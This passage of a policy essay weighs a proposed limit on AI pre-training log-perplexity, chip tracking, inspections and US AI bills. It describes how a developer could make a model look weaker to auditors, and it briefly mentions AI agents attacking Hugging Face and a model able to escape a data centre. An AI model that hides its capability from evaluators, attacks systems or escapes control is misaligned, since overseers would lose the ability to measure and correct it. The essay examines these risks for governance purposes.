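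Comparing companies is a smaller problem. A model's score depends on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file of 1,000 characters equally well, with errors that add up to 240. If one splits the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250, they score 0.80 and 0.96. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models 0.24. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily make a dataset for all the companies to share. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the part of the curve that looks flat.

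Cheating is harder to deal with. A company under a limit wants its model to look less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It would still be extremely capable, but its log-perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur. An auditor would notice that at once, but might miss a subtler version. If a model with a true log-perplexity of 0.68 gave the correct token a one-in-a-million probability in just 1% of cases, it would score about 0.81 and seem no better than a model from early 2026. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to reveal the capability the company had hidden.

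Nobody knows how low the score can go either, since some of what people write is unpredictable, so the same drop in score could be a huge advance or a modest one. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 on OpenAI's code removes half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.60, but only 17% if it is 0.30.

Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Years earlier, Gwern, a writer on AI, had complained that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard text, in a comment quoted in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*. Pachocki concedes much of this. He doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says that perhaps nobody is testing for it today. It might be the ability to find the cause of Alzheimer's disease, or to escape from a data centre, or both. So nobody can claim that a limit at 0.70 lies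 between the useful level and the dangerous one. Stopping there to examine the AI would still be worthwhile, but it offers much less assurance than the proposal to cap AI at a safe and useful level seems to.

### Finding the chips

However the limit is measured, someone has to ensure that no one secretly trains a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues would do this mainly by controlling chips, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make.

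The coalition would first find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, spies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. It would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (common Nvidia AI chips) outside a monitored data centre. Inside those centres, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might do some of the checking.

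Larger projects are harder to hide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The following table assumes that each H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly its speed in training.

| Chips | Approximate cost | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 3 hours | 4 months |

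A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary building, and almost any government could afford them, so some secret runs slightly above the 10²⁴ limit would probably escape notice. A secret run at Aguirre's limit would be harder to hide, because it would need a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town and a purchase of chips that the manufacturer could hardly overlook.

More efficient training would gradually remove this protection. If the computing needed for training falls threefold a year, in two years 16 chips will do what takes 144 today. To keep the same margin of safety, the coalition would have to lower the permitted number to two after two years and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable and research that would help people evade inspection. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of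 people have the skills to do the first kind of research, few enough for inspectors to interview and for intelligence agencies to watch. Developers of medium-sized models could use only methods on an approved list.

They have good reason to dislike this part of their own plan. An idea for training AI more efficiently can fit on a page, and the same idea might improve a model of protein folding. They promise exceptions for safe, specialised AI, but an official would have to decide whether a biologist's new method was specialised enough. Waiting for that decision could delay medical research even where the limit on computation would not.

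Inspecting data centres also does little about models that are already public. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run DeepSeek-R1, so anyone who has them could run it legally and without being noticed. A limit on new training works only if governments impose it before someone releases the weights of a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to find every copy.

### What governments and companies have agreed or proposed

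Nothing like this treaty exists, and Scher and colleagues say there is no political will for it. The companies have made a much looser promise, the White House accord on superintelligence. Altman, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says they agreed to establish standards and best practices for the safety of their systems. They still have to decide what the standards should measure, and Altman suggests that perplexity could help.

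Two bills in the US Congress would set up official evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Both would give the decision to a regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them.

| Proposal | What it would limit | How anyone would check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
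| Draft international agreement | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews and intelligence | Proposal by researchers |
| White House accord | Whatever standards the companies establish | Left to those standards, in Altman's description | Agreed by the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models without approval | Government evaluations | Bill |
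| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models and, if the government chooses, the rate at which capability grows | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing a model. That would protect the public from a dangerous product, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI. The SAFE AI Act is better suited to that danger because its evaluators would work where companies train and test their models. It would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will have grown 32-fold by then.

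Neither bill could bind Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the limit elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They would therefore pressure countries that stayed outside the agreement, starting with export controls and sanctions and going as far as disrupting a project if those failed. Their plan also lets countries keep their chips so that people can continue using existing AI. They accept that a government could therefore openly abandon the agreement and build a forbidden system before others could stop it. Destroying the chips would give other countries more warning, perhaps a decade, but patients would lose the existing AI that the limit was meant to preserve.

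### Whether an imperfect limit is worth having

Larsen and colleagues think a limit on log-perplexity would be good even though companies could game it and it doesn't cover later training. It would slow development somewhat, and the companies could amend it once it was in place. They worry more that companies would keep finding better methods without using them, and that someone might steal these methods or apply them all at once when the limit ended.

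Suppose again that AI stands at 50, gains 10 points a year and becomes dangerous at 70. With no limit, it reaches 70 in two years. A limit at 65 takes effect after a year and a half and holds for two years, while research continues. When the limit ends, companies apply what they have learned, and AI jumps to 85 within three months. The limit has delayed dangerous AI by about a year and a half, but AI then goes from 65 to 85 in three months instead of two years, which leaves people far less chance to notice a problem at 70 and stop. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much safety work people can do while AI is held at 65. Raising the limit in small steps, or limiting the research too, would improve the trade.

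Opponents say that any limit favours those who ignore it. This argument is strong if the limit leaves out a serious competitor, because the companies that comply would be behind after about six months. It is much weaker if the limit covers every country with large data centres, because the people most likely to cheat would then have few chips. A project with 1,000 chips would need 32 years to do a training run that a leading company could do in four months.

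But that advantage shrinks as methods improve. If the same project started five years from now, it could match that run in 16 months if the computation needed falls 1.9-fold a year, or in seven weeks if it falls threefold a year. Controlling chips can therefore make a limit last several years. For it to last much longer, governments would also have to control research, which is harder to inspect than a data centre and closer to the work that patients need.
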